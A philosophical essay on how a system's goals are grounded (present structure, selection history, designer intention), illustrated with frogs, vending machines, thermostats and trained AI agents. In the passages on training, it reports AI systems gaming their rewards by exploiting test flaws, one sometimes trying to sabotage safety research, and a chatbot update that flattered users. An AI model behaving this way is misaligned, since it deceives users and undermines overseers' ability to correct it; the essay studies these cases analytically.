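Teleosemantics is the project of explaining what a mental state is about by what it, or the mechanism behind it, is for. Because functions can go unfulfilled, it may explain how a thought can be false and a desire unsatisfied. Barandiaran and Rama want to keep the project but base it on self-maintenance instead of selection.

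Its standard test case is the frog, which snaps at flies but also at a lead pellet flicked past its nose, because its eyes respond to small, dark, moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were flies or other food. We can say that selection favoured the snap because it caught food, or because it caught small dark things. Fodor argued that the history fits both descriptions equally well and so can't determine what the frog's state is about.

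The test that separated warmth from weight gives a less simple answer here, because the flies' darkness and their nourishment both mattered. The frog wouldn't have snapped at the flies if they had been large and white, and snapping at small dark things wouldn't have fed it if they had been pellets. Darkness helped trigger the snapping, and nourishment made it beneficial. A theory of content has to specify which of these roles determines content.

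In *Biosemantics* (1989), Millikan argues that a signal's content depends on the systems that use it. The signal has historically helped the frog's tongue and stomach do their work only when there was food in front of the frog. On her account, the signal therefore means "food there", and a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has made a mistake.

In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander argues that a perceptual state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to. Experiments show that a toad's visual system responds to an object's size, shape and motion, not its nutritional value. On her view, a toad that snaps at a pellet correctly sees that something small and dark is moving, and is merely unlucky that it isn't food.

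Neander's answer fits better with how neuroscientists describe vision, since the eyes of a frog that snaps at a pellet are working properly. Millikan's is better suited to the question of what the snapping is meant to achieve. One could accept both and say that the frog sees a small dark thing and snaps in order to get food. This explains what the snap is for, but it credits the frog with an aim that the frog may be unable to distinguish from catching small dark things.

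Going by the payoff still leaves several possible goals. The snap puts a fly in the frog's stomach, the fly provides energy, and the energy helps the frog produce tadpoles. Okasha remarks that singling out one effect in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The history rules out many goals, such as feeding pellets to frogs, but someone who needs a single goal has to add a rule for choosing one effect from the chain.

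Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what agents are), adopted teleosemantics in the post *Teleosemantics!* (2023). He summarises it as the view that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. A map means something only to those who draw and read it, so if beliefs are like maps, as people often say, they need readers, whose own beliefs need readers in turn. Demski adopted the view to avoid this interpreter regress, since no further reader is necessary if optimisation can give a symbol its meaning.

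Demski uses "optimised" to cover more than natural selection, including a person correcting a map. That makes the theory easier to apply, but a person who corrects a map wants it to be accurate, so in that case the explanation includes a goal. The explanation ends the regress only if the optimisation that produced that person's own goals can be described without mentioning goals, as the copying of hearts can. His formula also covers only states that are supposed to match the world. For goals, we need the reverse, a state optimised to make the world match it.

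### New goals within a lifetime

Evolution takes many generations, so it can't have selected for a goal that a person forms in an afternoon. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports Ulrich Krohs's objection that Millikan's theory can't give functions to new traits, because nothing has selected them. Millikan can appeal to derived functions. A chameleon's skin may take on a new arrangement of colours when it sits on a carpet with a pattern that no chameleon has met before. The mechanism that changes the skin has the function of matching it to the background, so this arrangement has the derived function of matching this carpet.

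Garson thinks that selection within a lifetime can create functions directly. He defines a trait's function as an activity that contributed to the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Because retention counts, something can acquire a function by outlasting its rivals, without ever copying itself. For example, a caged rat might run, jump or pull a lever, but only pulling the lever brings food. The rat comes to pull the lever more often because doing so brought food, so the function of pulling it is to get food.

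Garson's main example comes from the brain. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, within a few months most neurons in its visual cortex respond only to the other eye, and they don't recover when the covered eye is opened. Disuse alone can't explain this, because a kitten deprived of sight in both eyes keeps neurons that respond to both. The connections from the open eye must displace those from the covered one. Garson concludes that the surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information, because that is why they survived.

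Fernando et al. (2012) argue that most selection processes proposed for the brain are selectionist but not truly Darwinian, because they contain no units that pass heritable variations on to copies. Garson can agree, because he claims only that any reason to say natural selection creates functions also applies to these processes. In both cases, an effect of the trait explains why the trait is there, and the trait can later fail to have that effect.

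Without the requirement of copying, the theory ascribes functions to some traits that shouldn't have them. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, but resisting erosion isn't what hardness is for. Garson first replied that the rocks don't form a population, because one rock's survival has no effect on another's. Neander asked him about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind the soft ones down. He answered that members of a population must affect many others, not just their neighbours. Critics then gave the examples of a rockfall and a tumbling machine, where each rock can hit many others. Garson later accepted that one of these criticisms requires a substantive revision of the theory.

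The copying requirement doesn't exclude every odd case either. Clay crystals can apparently grow, break and pass on their structure in a way that amounts to natural selection, but nobody thinks a crystal malfunctions if it fails to split.

Selection through both evolution and learning can also give one thing conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to pursue things such as food and sex, but in an addict, learning may have given it the function of pursuing cocaine instead. Garson regards this as an interesting consequence, not a fault, and it describes addiction fairly well. But it also means that a system's history may give it more than one goal.

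### Training as a history of selection

Developers train many AI systems by a process like the rat's. In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts a network so that rewarded actions become more likely. Since the probabilities of the available actions must add up to one, each action gains at the expense of the others, which is a kind of competition, as Garson's theory requires. The program makes the small changes to the network's connections that it calculates would have made the reward more likely, rather than copying successful variants. Training therefore fits Garson's broad definition of selection better than Millikan's, which is based on copying, though one could also say that a trained disposition derives its function from the training program.

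Even if training is a history of selection, we can't always read a network's goals off its rewards. Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles, and the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. The agents had kept their abilities but were using them for something other than reaching the coin, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation.

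The agent's case is like the frog's. Only the coin produced the reward, so reaching the end would have earned nothing if the researchers had removed the coin during training. Training therefore selected running to the right because it got coins. By Millikan's standard, the agent runs in order to get the coin, and its running fails to serve that purpose when it runs past the coin. But the agent had learned to use the end of the level to guide its movement, and a theory closer to Neander's would ascribe its goal on that basis. We can use the first description to identify what went wrong and the second to predict where the agent will run.

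More training of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because if the coin is always at the end of the level, going for the coin and going to the end earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only a few per cent of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often. In a run of 10,000 levels, 2% would be 200 levels in which running straight to the end could miss the coin, so training could select against that policy. Unlike biologists, who can't rerun the frog's evolution with white flies, a developer can change the levels and train again.

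Another of their experiments shows how a means can take the place of an end. Agents earned rewards by opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training, keys were scarcer than chests, so collecting another key was always useful. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could no longer use.

Later work has found that training on the same rewarded outputs can produce different dispositions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave malicious or harmful answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Training on the same kind of code didn't have this effect when the requests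 included the explanation that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

Researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests that determined its reward. It also began to misbehave in other settings, and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

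A plausible explanation is that training strengthens whichever disposition already in the network would best account for the rewarded output in its context. Writing insecure code for someone who hasn't asked for it fits a disposition to harm people, while writing it for a teacher fits a disposition to help. Selection can favour only the alternatives that are present, which is why variation, the third of Buller's conditions, matters here. A log of outputs and rewards is therefore not enough history to ascribe a goal, because it omits what the network was like before training, how the task was presented, and which other dispositions would have earned the same reward.

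## Grounding the goal in a designer's intention

On the view that designers ground goals, an artefact's goal is to do whatever its maker meant it to do. The CoinRun researchers wanted agents that collected coins, so they could call it a mistake when the agents ran past the coin, without needing a theory of selection.

This view accounts well for artefacts that have never worked. Suppose an inventor builds a flying machine that never leaves the ground. Nothing in its structure keeps it in the air, and it isn't a copy of earlier machines that flew, yet it is plainly a failed flying machine. Millikan can agree, but only by deriving the machine's function from the inventor's wish to fly.

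### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett tests the view on an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a US quarter, the coin detector enters a state, Q, and accepts the coin. A metal disc of the right size and weight also puts it in Q. Physically, the device could just as well be a detector of quarters and discs that never makes a mistake. It counts as a quarter detector, and accepting a disc counts as a mistake, only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

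Someone then moves the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 came from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish the two coins. Accepting a quarter-balboa was an error in the United States. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, accepting one is now a success for a Panamanian drinks company, and accepting a US quarter is the error.

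Dennett, following Millikan, says that whether accepting a quarter-balboa is an error or a success depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the local drinks franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a success. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance is neither a success nor an error. Once somebody notices that it is useful and puts it to work, later acceptances count as successes. Dennett then imagines that the machine has a counter, which reads 1,435,792 when it leaves the United States, and asks whether this record of past service would change our minds. He thinks it wouldn't, even if the new owner forgot to reset the counter.

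So the maker decides what the machine is for only at first, because she is the first to select it for something. A later owner can select it for something else. Under the same rule, the thermostat that the storm assembled would gain the goal of maintaining 22 degrees if the shed's owner kept it because that temperature suits her tomatoes.

Often there is no need to choose between the maker's intention and the user's. A broken drinks machine can be a bad coin detector for its maker and a good doorstop for its user. The two intentions conflict only when maker and user judge the same event differently. Suppose the manufacturer leases the machine to a café on condition that it takes only US quarters, while the café's owner is glad that it takes quarter-balboas too. No further fact about the machine determines whose intention counts. The lease might, but only in the sense of who is entitled to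 decide, which is a separate question. A formalism can represent accepting a quarter-balboa as an error for the manufacturer and a success for the café. If it has to return a single goal, it needs a rule for whose intention takes priority, and that rule should be stated as part of the frame.

### Are people artefacts too?

Dennett applies the same reasoning to human beings. He compares us to a robot that protects a sleeper for four centuries, with our genes in the sleeper's place. He concludes that if what our thoughts mean depends on what selection favoured them for, we have no special authority about what they mean. He also concludes that when two accounts of their meaning are equally well supported, no deeper fact decides between them.

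Dennett's example is Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose somebody secretly moves Jones to a planet that has no horses, only "schmorses", which look the same to anyone but a trained biologist. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse? Searle and others hold that there must be a fact about which belief Jones has, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks Jones's case is like the drinks machine's.

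Searle's reply is based on his comparison of intentionality with biological processes such as lactation and photosynthesis. Evolution explains how cows came to produce milk, but the cows themselves produce it. In the same way, evolution could have produced brains that have intentionality of their own. He also holds that nature contains only causes, and that people assign functions according to what they value. If so, genes never intended us to do anything, and our purposes can't derive from any intention of theirs.

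Searle is right that having a cause is different from having a maker with intentions. But Dennett denies that Jones's brain settles whether his thought is about horses or schmorses, and the comparison with milk doesn't show otherwise.

Dennett's robot is also a problem for the simple view that an artefact's goal is what its maker meant it to do. The robot takes up projects that harm the sleeper. The simple view can't count these as its goals, yet anyone predicting the robot would have to take them into account. Similarly, a couple who decide not to have children may be failing at what they evolved to do, which is to pass on their genes, but nobody would predict their behaviour by ascribing to them a wish for offspring. A formalism should record what something is meant to do separately from what it is trying to do, because the two can differ.

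### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who programs a robot usually has to write her intention down as a reward function, and she may write it badly. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot treat this written reward, which they call the proxy, as evidence about what the designer wanted rather than as a definition of it.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only lawns and paths in mind, and it doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava. The robot assumes that Alice was more likely to write a given proxy the better it would have worked, by her own lights, in the environment she had in mind:

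P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β × E[ w\* · φ(ξ) ] )

Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote for each kind of terrain, w\* for the weights she intended, and M̃ for the training environment. The route ξ is one the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, and φ(ξ) counts the squares of each terrain on it. The number β measures how well Alice writes rewards; at β = 0 she writes them at random. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w\* from w̃.

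For example, suppose that β = 1 and that two equally long routes lead to the target in training, one with four squares of grass and one with none. Alice writes a weight of −1 for grass, when her only other option was +1. If she really dislikes grass, her proxy earns 0 and the alternative would have earned −4, so the probability that she writes −1 is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%. If she actually likes grass, that probability is about 2%. A robot that began with even odds is now about 98% sure that she dislikes grass.

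The robot learns nothing about lava, however, because there was none in training. Suppose lava's true weight might be −10, 0 or +10, and Alice's file gives it 0. All three possibilities predict her choice equally well, so the robot still gives each a probability of one third, despite the zero in the file.

If the training map had contained lava, the robot could have safely concluded from the same weight of 0 that Alice doesn't mind lava. Suppose each square costs 1, and the robot can take a shortcut of five squares, two of them lava, or a detour of nine squares of dirt. With a weight of 0 for lava, it takes the shortcut, and with a weight of −10, it takes the detour. If the true weight were −10, the shortcut would earn −25 and the detour −9, so Alice would write 0 by mistake only about once in nine million times. The likelihood depends on the training environment because a designer's omission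 is informative only about situations that she considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way we understand "some of the apples are red" to imply that not all are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

A robot that is uncertain about lava must also plan cautiously to avoid it. Suppose it first encounters the shortcut after training. The possible rewards for lava, −10, 0 and +10, average 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, as would one that takes its stated reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. It takes the detour, which is certain to earn −9, because the shortcut could earn as little as −25.

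They tested this on simulated maps with 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that obeyed the proxy, even when it received only raw sensor data, with no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into the terrains Alice knew about. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the robot that obeyed the proxy. The cautious robot had to infer Alice's wishes from routes planned over the sorted terrain, which made the inference harder. They acknowledge that caution also has a drawback, because the robot would walk around an unexpected pot of gold.

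Later work still has the robot infer what the designer intended, but changes how it learns this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the robot ask the designer to choose between candidate rewards, selecting the questions it expects to be most informative. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) instead treats a trained language model's outputs as expert demonstrations and reconstructs a reward that would explain them. This is useful when nobody outside the company has seen the original reward, but it recovers what training instilled, which may not be what the developers intended.

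*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also assumes a true reward that the agent doesn't know and a proxy that approximates it. In its model, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the agent's environment. That assumption fits a designer who writes the proxy without having seen where the agent will work, but not one who visits the site and adjusts the proxy to what she finds.

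All of this work assumes that a true reward exists. *Active Inverse Reward Design* says that the designer knows it "implicitly". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that her errors are random, though they plan to study systematic ones. If Alice always forgets the neighbours, for instance, the robot will keep inferring from her proxies that she doesn't care about them.

### Having the system look for its maker

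In inverse reward design, the robot is told who its designer is. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed that an AI should work this out for itself. She first called the proposal PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. *The learning theoretic agenda: status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a later version, which she now calls computational superimitation. It specifies mathematically what an AI should optimise, but nobody yet knows how to build an AI that follows this specification.

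In the original version, the AI considers many hypotheses about the universe and does the following for each:

1. It finds the agents. A program counts as an agent if it serves some simple goal much better than a random policy would.
2. It finds its precursors. An agent H is a precursor of the AI if there is some policy that H could have followed that would have prevented the AI from ever running.
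3. It sorts the precursors and decides which of them are the humans it should serve.
4. It works out what those humans want from their policies before the AI existed, and acts on a combination of their goals.

The fourth step uses only the past so that the AI has nothing to gain by changing what people want.

The test for precursors excludes very little. The programmer who started the AI passes because she could have left it switched off, but so does her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and so do distant aliens, who could have invaded before she was born. Almost everyone alive at the time could have stopped the project, so nearly all of the selection has to happen in the third step.

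Kosoy's later method relies on how closely the AI and the candidate interact. For example, the AI might start up in a room with one person, who reads its screen while it watches her through a camera. Each affects the other within seconds, and nobody else interacts with the AI as closely at the start.

| Candidate | Could have prevented the AI? | In a tight loop with it from the start? |
|---|---|---|
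| Programmer at the terminal | Yes | Yes |
| Programmer who left last year | Yes | No |
| Customer who buys access later | Probably | No |
| Natural selection, if it is an agent | Yes | No, since it responds over generations |

This chooses the nearest person, who may not be the person the AI ought to serve. If the company's directors are at home and an intern is on the night shift, the AI will serve the intern. Kosoy also warns that there must be no other agents in the room. Whoever arranges the room therefore decides whose goals the AI will adopt, and the AI never examines the intention behind that decision.

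The test for precursors may also fail to detect the programmer if a hypothesis already implies that she creates the AI, because supposing that she doesn't would contradict the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests testing less detailed versions of the hypothesis as well. The AI might also conclude that it is in a simulation and that its real makers are the people running the simulation. The first version of the proposal used a rough classifier to discard such hypotheses. Kosoy has since argued that simulators couldn't loosen the loop between the AI and its user, because a convincing simulation must compute the user's replies. If the simulators were also in a tight enough loop with the AI, more than one agent would qualify as the user, and the AI would discard that hypothesis. Kosoy hopes to turn these arguments into a theorem.

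The measure of agency can also let contrived goals back in. It gives a goal U the score

−log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U) − K(U)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. Take a thermostat that makes 1,000 decisions, some of them wrong, according to a rule that takes 100 bits to state. If we generate random policies by tossing coins, one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ makes exactly the same decisions. The goal "decide exactly like this" therefore scores 1,000 − 100 = 900. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" may take only 30 bits to state, but because of the thermostat's mistakes, perhaps one random policy in 2⁶⁰⁰ does as well by it, so it scores 570 and loses. If simple policies are more likely to come up than complicated ones, the result can be reversed. A policy that takes 100 bits to state then turns up about once in 2¹⁰⁰ draws, and the contrived goal scores roughly zero.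 So the choice of what counts as random decides which goal wins.

Other critics object that people don't have utility functions, or that each person is really several agents. Kosoy replies that when we ask whether an AI is good or safe, we already assume that we have values for it to meet. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which isn't perfectly well defined either but is useful in astronomy. She adds that several agents in one person might cooperate so well that they act as one, and that we can complicate the theory if the simple model fails. These are good reasons to start with a single utility function, but they don't guarantee that we can infer one from a person's behaviour. Kosoy notes that the method could identify someone's goals precisely only if that person already pursued them perfectly, in which case an assistant would have nothing to improve. For anyone else,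 errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability.

The underlying theory also had trouble with ordinary human preferences. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains that the theory treats whether something exists as a matter of whether a particular computation is running anywhere in the universe. In its original form, the theory could only represent agents for whom running more computations is never worse, which excluded anyone who wants there to be less suffering. Kosoy added a note to her article saying that there now seems to be a satisfactory solution.

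### When a developer publishes its intentions

Some AI companies publish what they want their models to do, so no one has to infer it. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, endorsing their doubts and encouraging their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

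In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new model, though some of the company's expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

The flattery was an error by OpenAI's published standard but at least partly a success by the standard of the ratings. In that respect the users resemble the Panamanian franchise holder, who selected the machine for what its makers would have called a fault, except that he knew what he was choosing. A user who gives a thumbs-up to one pleasant answer isn't choosing an adviser who flatters. Like Alice's zero for lava, the click is evidence of what the person wants only in the situation they were considering.

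We can use the Model Spec to judge that the model went wrong, but anyone who had used it to predict the model's behavior that week would have been mistaken. The spec may also leave out some of what the company wanted, since a company can sincerely want honest answers and also want people to enjoy using its product.

### Makers who disagree, don't know or don't exist

Most artefacts have more than one maker. Suppose three partners design a thermostat and rank their aims for it differently.

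| Partner | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Comfort | Economy | Silence |
| Ben | Economy | Silence | Comfort |
| Cleo | Silence | Comfort | Economy |

Ana and Cleo put comfort above economy, Ana and Ben put economy above silence, and Ben and Cleo put silence above comfort. Whichever aim we pick, two of the three partners prefer another. Their intentions alone don't give the thermostat a main goal, though they do rule out some goals, such as wasting fuel, which none of them wanted. To choose a main goal, we need a rule for combining their intentions, and the theorist has to supply it unless the partners agreed on one.

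A single maker may not know what she wants. Alice never thought about lava, but we can say she intended the robot to avoid it, because she would have said so at once if asked. Her answer would resolve the robot's uncertainty. If the quickest route crosses a meadow where children have laid out a game, Alice might hesitate, and her answer might depend on whether someone mentioned the children or the delay first. In that case, she has no intention about the meadow for the robot to discover until she decides. Inverse reward design would still assign a probability to every possible weight, as if one of them were correct.

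Hearts have no designer. Dennett's essay *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* takes its title from a nineteenth-century critic, who complained that on Darwin's theory something could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic understood the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. If natural selection understands and intends nothing, then no designer's intention can explain why hearts are for pumping. Ascribing a function to the heart therefore requires either a historical ground, which is selection itself, or a structural one, which is the heart's contribution to keeping the body alive.

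### Why a designer can't come last

A designer's intention can't be where the explanation of a system's goal ends, even when the system has a single designer who knows what she wants. To intend that a thermostat keep a room at 20 degrees is already to have a goal, so if every goal came from a designer's intention, hers would have to come from another designer's intention, and so on.

Grounding the thermostat's goal in the designer's blueprint instead of her mind does not end the chain of explanation. Although a blueprint has no goals, its marks mean "20 degrees" only because she used them to mean it, or because people read them that way. The same is true of published specifications and reward functions. Saying that the designer gave herself her goals does not end the chain either. A woman who resolves to become an engineer does so for the sake of something she already wants, so her resolution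 depends on an earlier goal.

The explanation therefore has to continue with structure, history, a primitive or an observer, and the two formalisms do this differently. Inverse reward design treats the true reward as a primitive, an unknown quantity in the model, and doesn't explain why Alice has it. PreDCA goes further by giving a formula for ascribing goals to the maker herself. The formula compares her policy with random ones and penalises complicated goals, so it depends on how she is disposed to act and on what the theorist counts as random and simple.

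Part of a theory of goals can reasonably appeal to the designer's intention without explaining that intention, though this would be a defect in a complete theory. When a tenant asks why an agent can sign her lease, it is enough to say that the landlord authorised him. Why the landlord owns the building is a different question, with a different kind of answer, and the first answer isn't worse for leaving it open. Similarly, the engineer's intention explains why 22 degrees is an error for a factory thermostat with its dial at 20, and biology or psychology can explain why the engineer has intentions at all.

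A goal that comes only from a designer can't be more definite than the designer's intention. If there is no fact about whether the engineer meant 20 degrees at the sensor or 20 degrees on average across the room, there is no fact about which one the thermostat has missed, however precisely we model its workings. The designer's goals must also be defined without reference to the product. If an assistant gradually persuades its developers to want whatever it already does, and their present wishes set the standard, it can no longer fail. Kosoy's rule of looking only at what people wanted before the AI existed prevents this, but it also means that the AI must ignore later changes of mind, even those its own influence didn't cause.

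## Choosing a ground: what each one costs

A working factory thermostat holds its room at 20 degrees, as earlier copies of its mechanism did and as its designer intended, so we ascribe the same goal to it whichever ground we choose. The choice matters when the grounds support different goals, as in the following constructed example.

A firm trains a neural network to control heating. The network receives a sensor reading and the outdoor temperature, and it sets the boiler's power. The firm wants rooms at 20 degrees, and in every training building the sensor reading matches the room temperature. The firm then freezes the network and sells it. In one new building, the sensor sits beside a radiator and reads 4 degrees too high. The network keeps the reading at 20, so the room stays at 16.

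### Is the controller succeeding?

If we ground the goal in present structure, the controller's goal is to keep the reading at 20, and it does this well. When an open window lowers the reading, the controller raises the boiler's power until the reading returns to 20. It makes no such correction for the room's temperature, which stays at 16 all winter.

If we ground the goal in the makers' intention, the controller is failing. The firm wanted warm rooms and cared about the reading only as a sign of the room's temperature.

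If we ground the goal in history, the goal we ascribe depends on what training selected for. In the firm's log, every reading matches the room temperature, so the log can't show whether training strengthened the network's habits because they kept the reading at 20 or because they kept the room at 20.

There may still be a fact about this, as there is about whether selection favoured the polar bear's coat for its warmth or its weight. If the training program calculated the reward from the sensor, a warm sensor in a cold room would have earned the full reward, so training selected for the reading. If the program instead used a separate thermometer in the middle of the room, training selected for the room's temperature. The log would be the same either way, so we would have to find out how the firm set up the reward.

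*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a training situation as failing to distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. None of the firm's training buildings distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy "keep the reading at 20".

A few training buildings with badly placed sensors may not be enough to rule out a controller that follows the sensor reading. Suppose a controller scores between 0 and 1 in each building, and one training building in 100 has a badly placed sensor. A controller that follows the reading then scores at most 0.01 below the best average. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this controller. If 90% of the customers' buildings have badly placed sensors, and the controller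 loses more than half a point in each, it loses more than 0.45 points on average after sale.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that another training objective avoids this. The trainer looks for situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible policy, and trains it on those. For the firm, these would be the buildings with badly placed sensors. The comparison with the best possible policy matters because every controller scores low in a building with a broken boiler, and none can learn anything there. In their simulated mazes, existing methods of this kind learned the wrong goal less often than ordinary training, though they still sometimes did. This approach also requires a reliable reward in the situations it selects, so the firm would need a thermometer away from the radiator.

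### An accidental duplicate and a new owner

Suppose a random-number generator happens to produce the same file as the firm's network, and someone installs it in the same cold building. The duplicate regulates the reading as the original does, so the structural verdict is the same for both. But nobody made the duplicate for a purpose, and no training shaped it. It therefore can't fail by a maker's standard and, like Swampman on his first day, can't yet fail by a historical one.

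Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that such a system could acquire a standard quickly. He imagines that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles a robot that runs along the bench and always stops at a place T. A random event then changes where it stops. Shea holds that nothing so far settles whether the robot has gone wrong or has a new aim. But suppose there is a power source at T and the robot has already recharged there. Then stopping at T is part of the reason it is still running and still disposed to stop there, so stopping elsewhere now counts as a failure.

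His formal definition is stricter than this story, because it counts helping a system to persist only if the system is an organism. To give the robot a function under that definition, we need another version he describes, in which a successful recharge determines the place the robot will seek in future. That is a simple form of learning. The duplicate controller can't learn, so it would never acquire a function this way.

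Suppose a wine merchant buys the building with the original controller and wants her stock at 16 degrees. Like the new owner of the drinks machine in Panama, she can count as a success what the makers count as a failure. If she tries several controllers and keeps this one because it holds the room at 16, it also gains a new history of selection. But its structure hasn't changed, so if an electrician moves the sensor away from the radiator, the room will warm to 20.

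### The grounds compared

No ground provides everything that people want from an ascription of goals.

| What one may want | Present structure | History | Designer's intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict of malfunction | For living things at most | Yes | Yes |
| A verdict without records of the past | Yes | No | Only if the designer can still answer |
| Prediction in new conditions | Good | Rough | Poor |
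| Cheap evidence | At first | No | Often |
| One rule for organisms and artefacts | Regulation yes, self-maintenance no | Nearly | No |
| An end to the regress | Yes, unless a symbol needs a reader | Yes | No |

**Malfunction.** Shea describes a guided missile that misrepresents its own location and so reliably lands a kilometre north of its target. If its aim were whatever it robustly brings about, the missile would be working perfectly and aiming a kilometre further north. The controller raises the same difficulty. Self-maintenance gives a stricter standard for bodies, and Barandiaran and Rama add that it depends on the state of the rest of the body, so someone who hasn't breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster. But this standard doesn't apply to the controller, because its parts don't depend on a warm room. History and intention allow for malfunction because neither changes when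 the system's behaviour does.

**Records.** A technician who finds the controller in an abandoned building can use a thermometer and a candle to discover what it regulates. She can't discover how the firm calculated the reward, and if the firm has closed, she may have nobody to ask what it wanted. The controller may still have a function even if she can't find out what it is. Okasha makes a similar point against Ernest Nagel, who rejected the view that an inner program makes a process goal-directed, partly because observers can't see the program. Okasha replies that what makes a process goal-directed is a separate question from how we recognise it.

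Rosa Cao has a different worry about history. She thinks the concept of representation we want is about the present, while the naturalistic account of it refers to the past. She proposes basing functions on the forces or mechanisms responsible for a history of selection, instead of on the history itself. For example, if a caretaker adjusts the controller whenever tenants complain, a process at work now pushes the room towards 20 degrees.

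Shea's book gives reasons to doubt that this can work in general. A disposition that a system isn't currently exercising is unlike an object held in place by a continuous force. Asking which outcomes would be stabilised if they occurred doesn't help, because almost any outcome could be stabilised through some series of accidents. A future benefit also can't explain the system's present behaviour. The caretaker avoids some of these difficulties because he is a definite mechanism with a definite effect, but then his own goals are part of the explanation.

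**Prediction.** Once we know that the controller regulates the sensor's reading, we can predict that the room will be at 16 degrees if the sensor is beside the radiator, and at 24 if a draught makes it read 4 degrees too low. If we went by the makers' intention, we would predict 20 in both cases.

A system's training history is only a rough guide to its goals. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that when several policies do equally well in training, which one the network learns depends on its built-in tendencies and on chance, such as its random starting values. They trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available as protection. In its training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early and went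 on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training explains why it collected too many shields. But it still collected some apples, and we couldn't have predicted the balance between the two from its training history alone.

**Evidence.** Watching a system is easy, but it often doesn't show whether the system has the wrong goal or lacks ability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) mentions a system that learned from its training images to treat tumours pictured with rulers as malignant. We can describe this system as good at finding rulers or as bad at finding cancer.

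Shah and colleagues separate the two descriptions by calling a system capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training it from scratch. The controller qualifies easily, since in the new building only its target reading has to change, from 20 to 24. By their definition, it can heat the room properly and is pursuing something else. They call the definition provisional, and capability under it is a matter of degree because it depends on how quick the tuning is.

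Evidence about structure becomes harder to get when we need new test buildings or have to look inside the network. Evidence about history is hard to get from the start, because we need to know how the firm calculated the reward and which other policies could have earned it. Asking the makers takes almost no effort if they are available and know what they want.

**Organisms and artefacts.** The same definition of regulation covers a controller and a body that keeps its temperature steady. Self-maintenance applies less widely, and Barandiaran and Rama contrast living things with rocks, tables and cars. A historical account covers hearts and trained networks, but it covers a one-off device only by deriving the device's function from its inventor. An account based on designers' intentions doesn't cover wild animals.

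Structure and history can end the regress for the reasons given earlier, subject to the reservation about represented goals in the table. The firm's wishes explain why the training program rewarded the effects it did, but which effects it rewarded is an ordinary causal fact. A designer's intention can't end the regress, which is why Shea includes deliberate design in his theory but sets it aside when he explains where content originally comes from.

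### Match the ground to the question

A tenant in the cold building who wants to know what the controller will do when the weather changes needs to know its structure. If she wants to know whether it does what was asked, she needs to know who asked and for what, because the firm asked for 20 degrees and the wine merchant would ask for 16.

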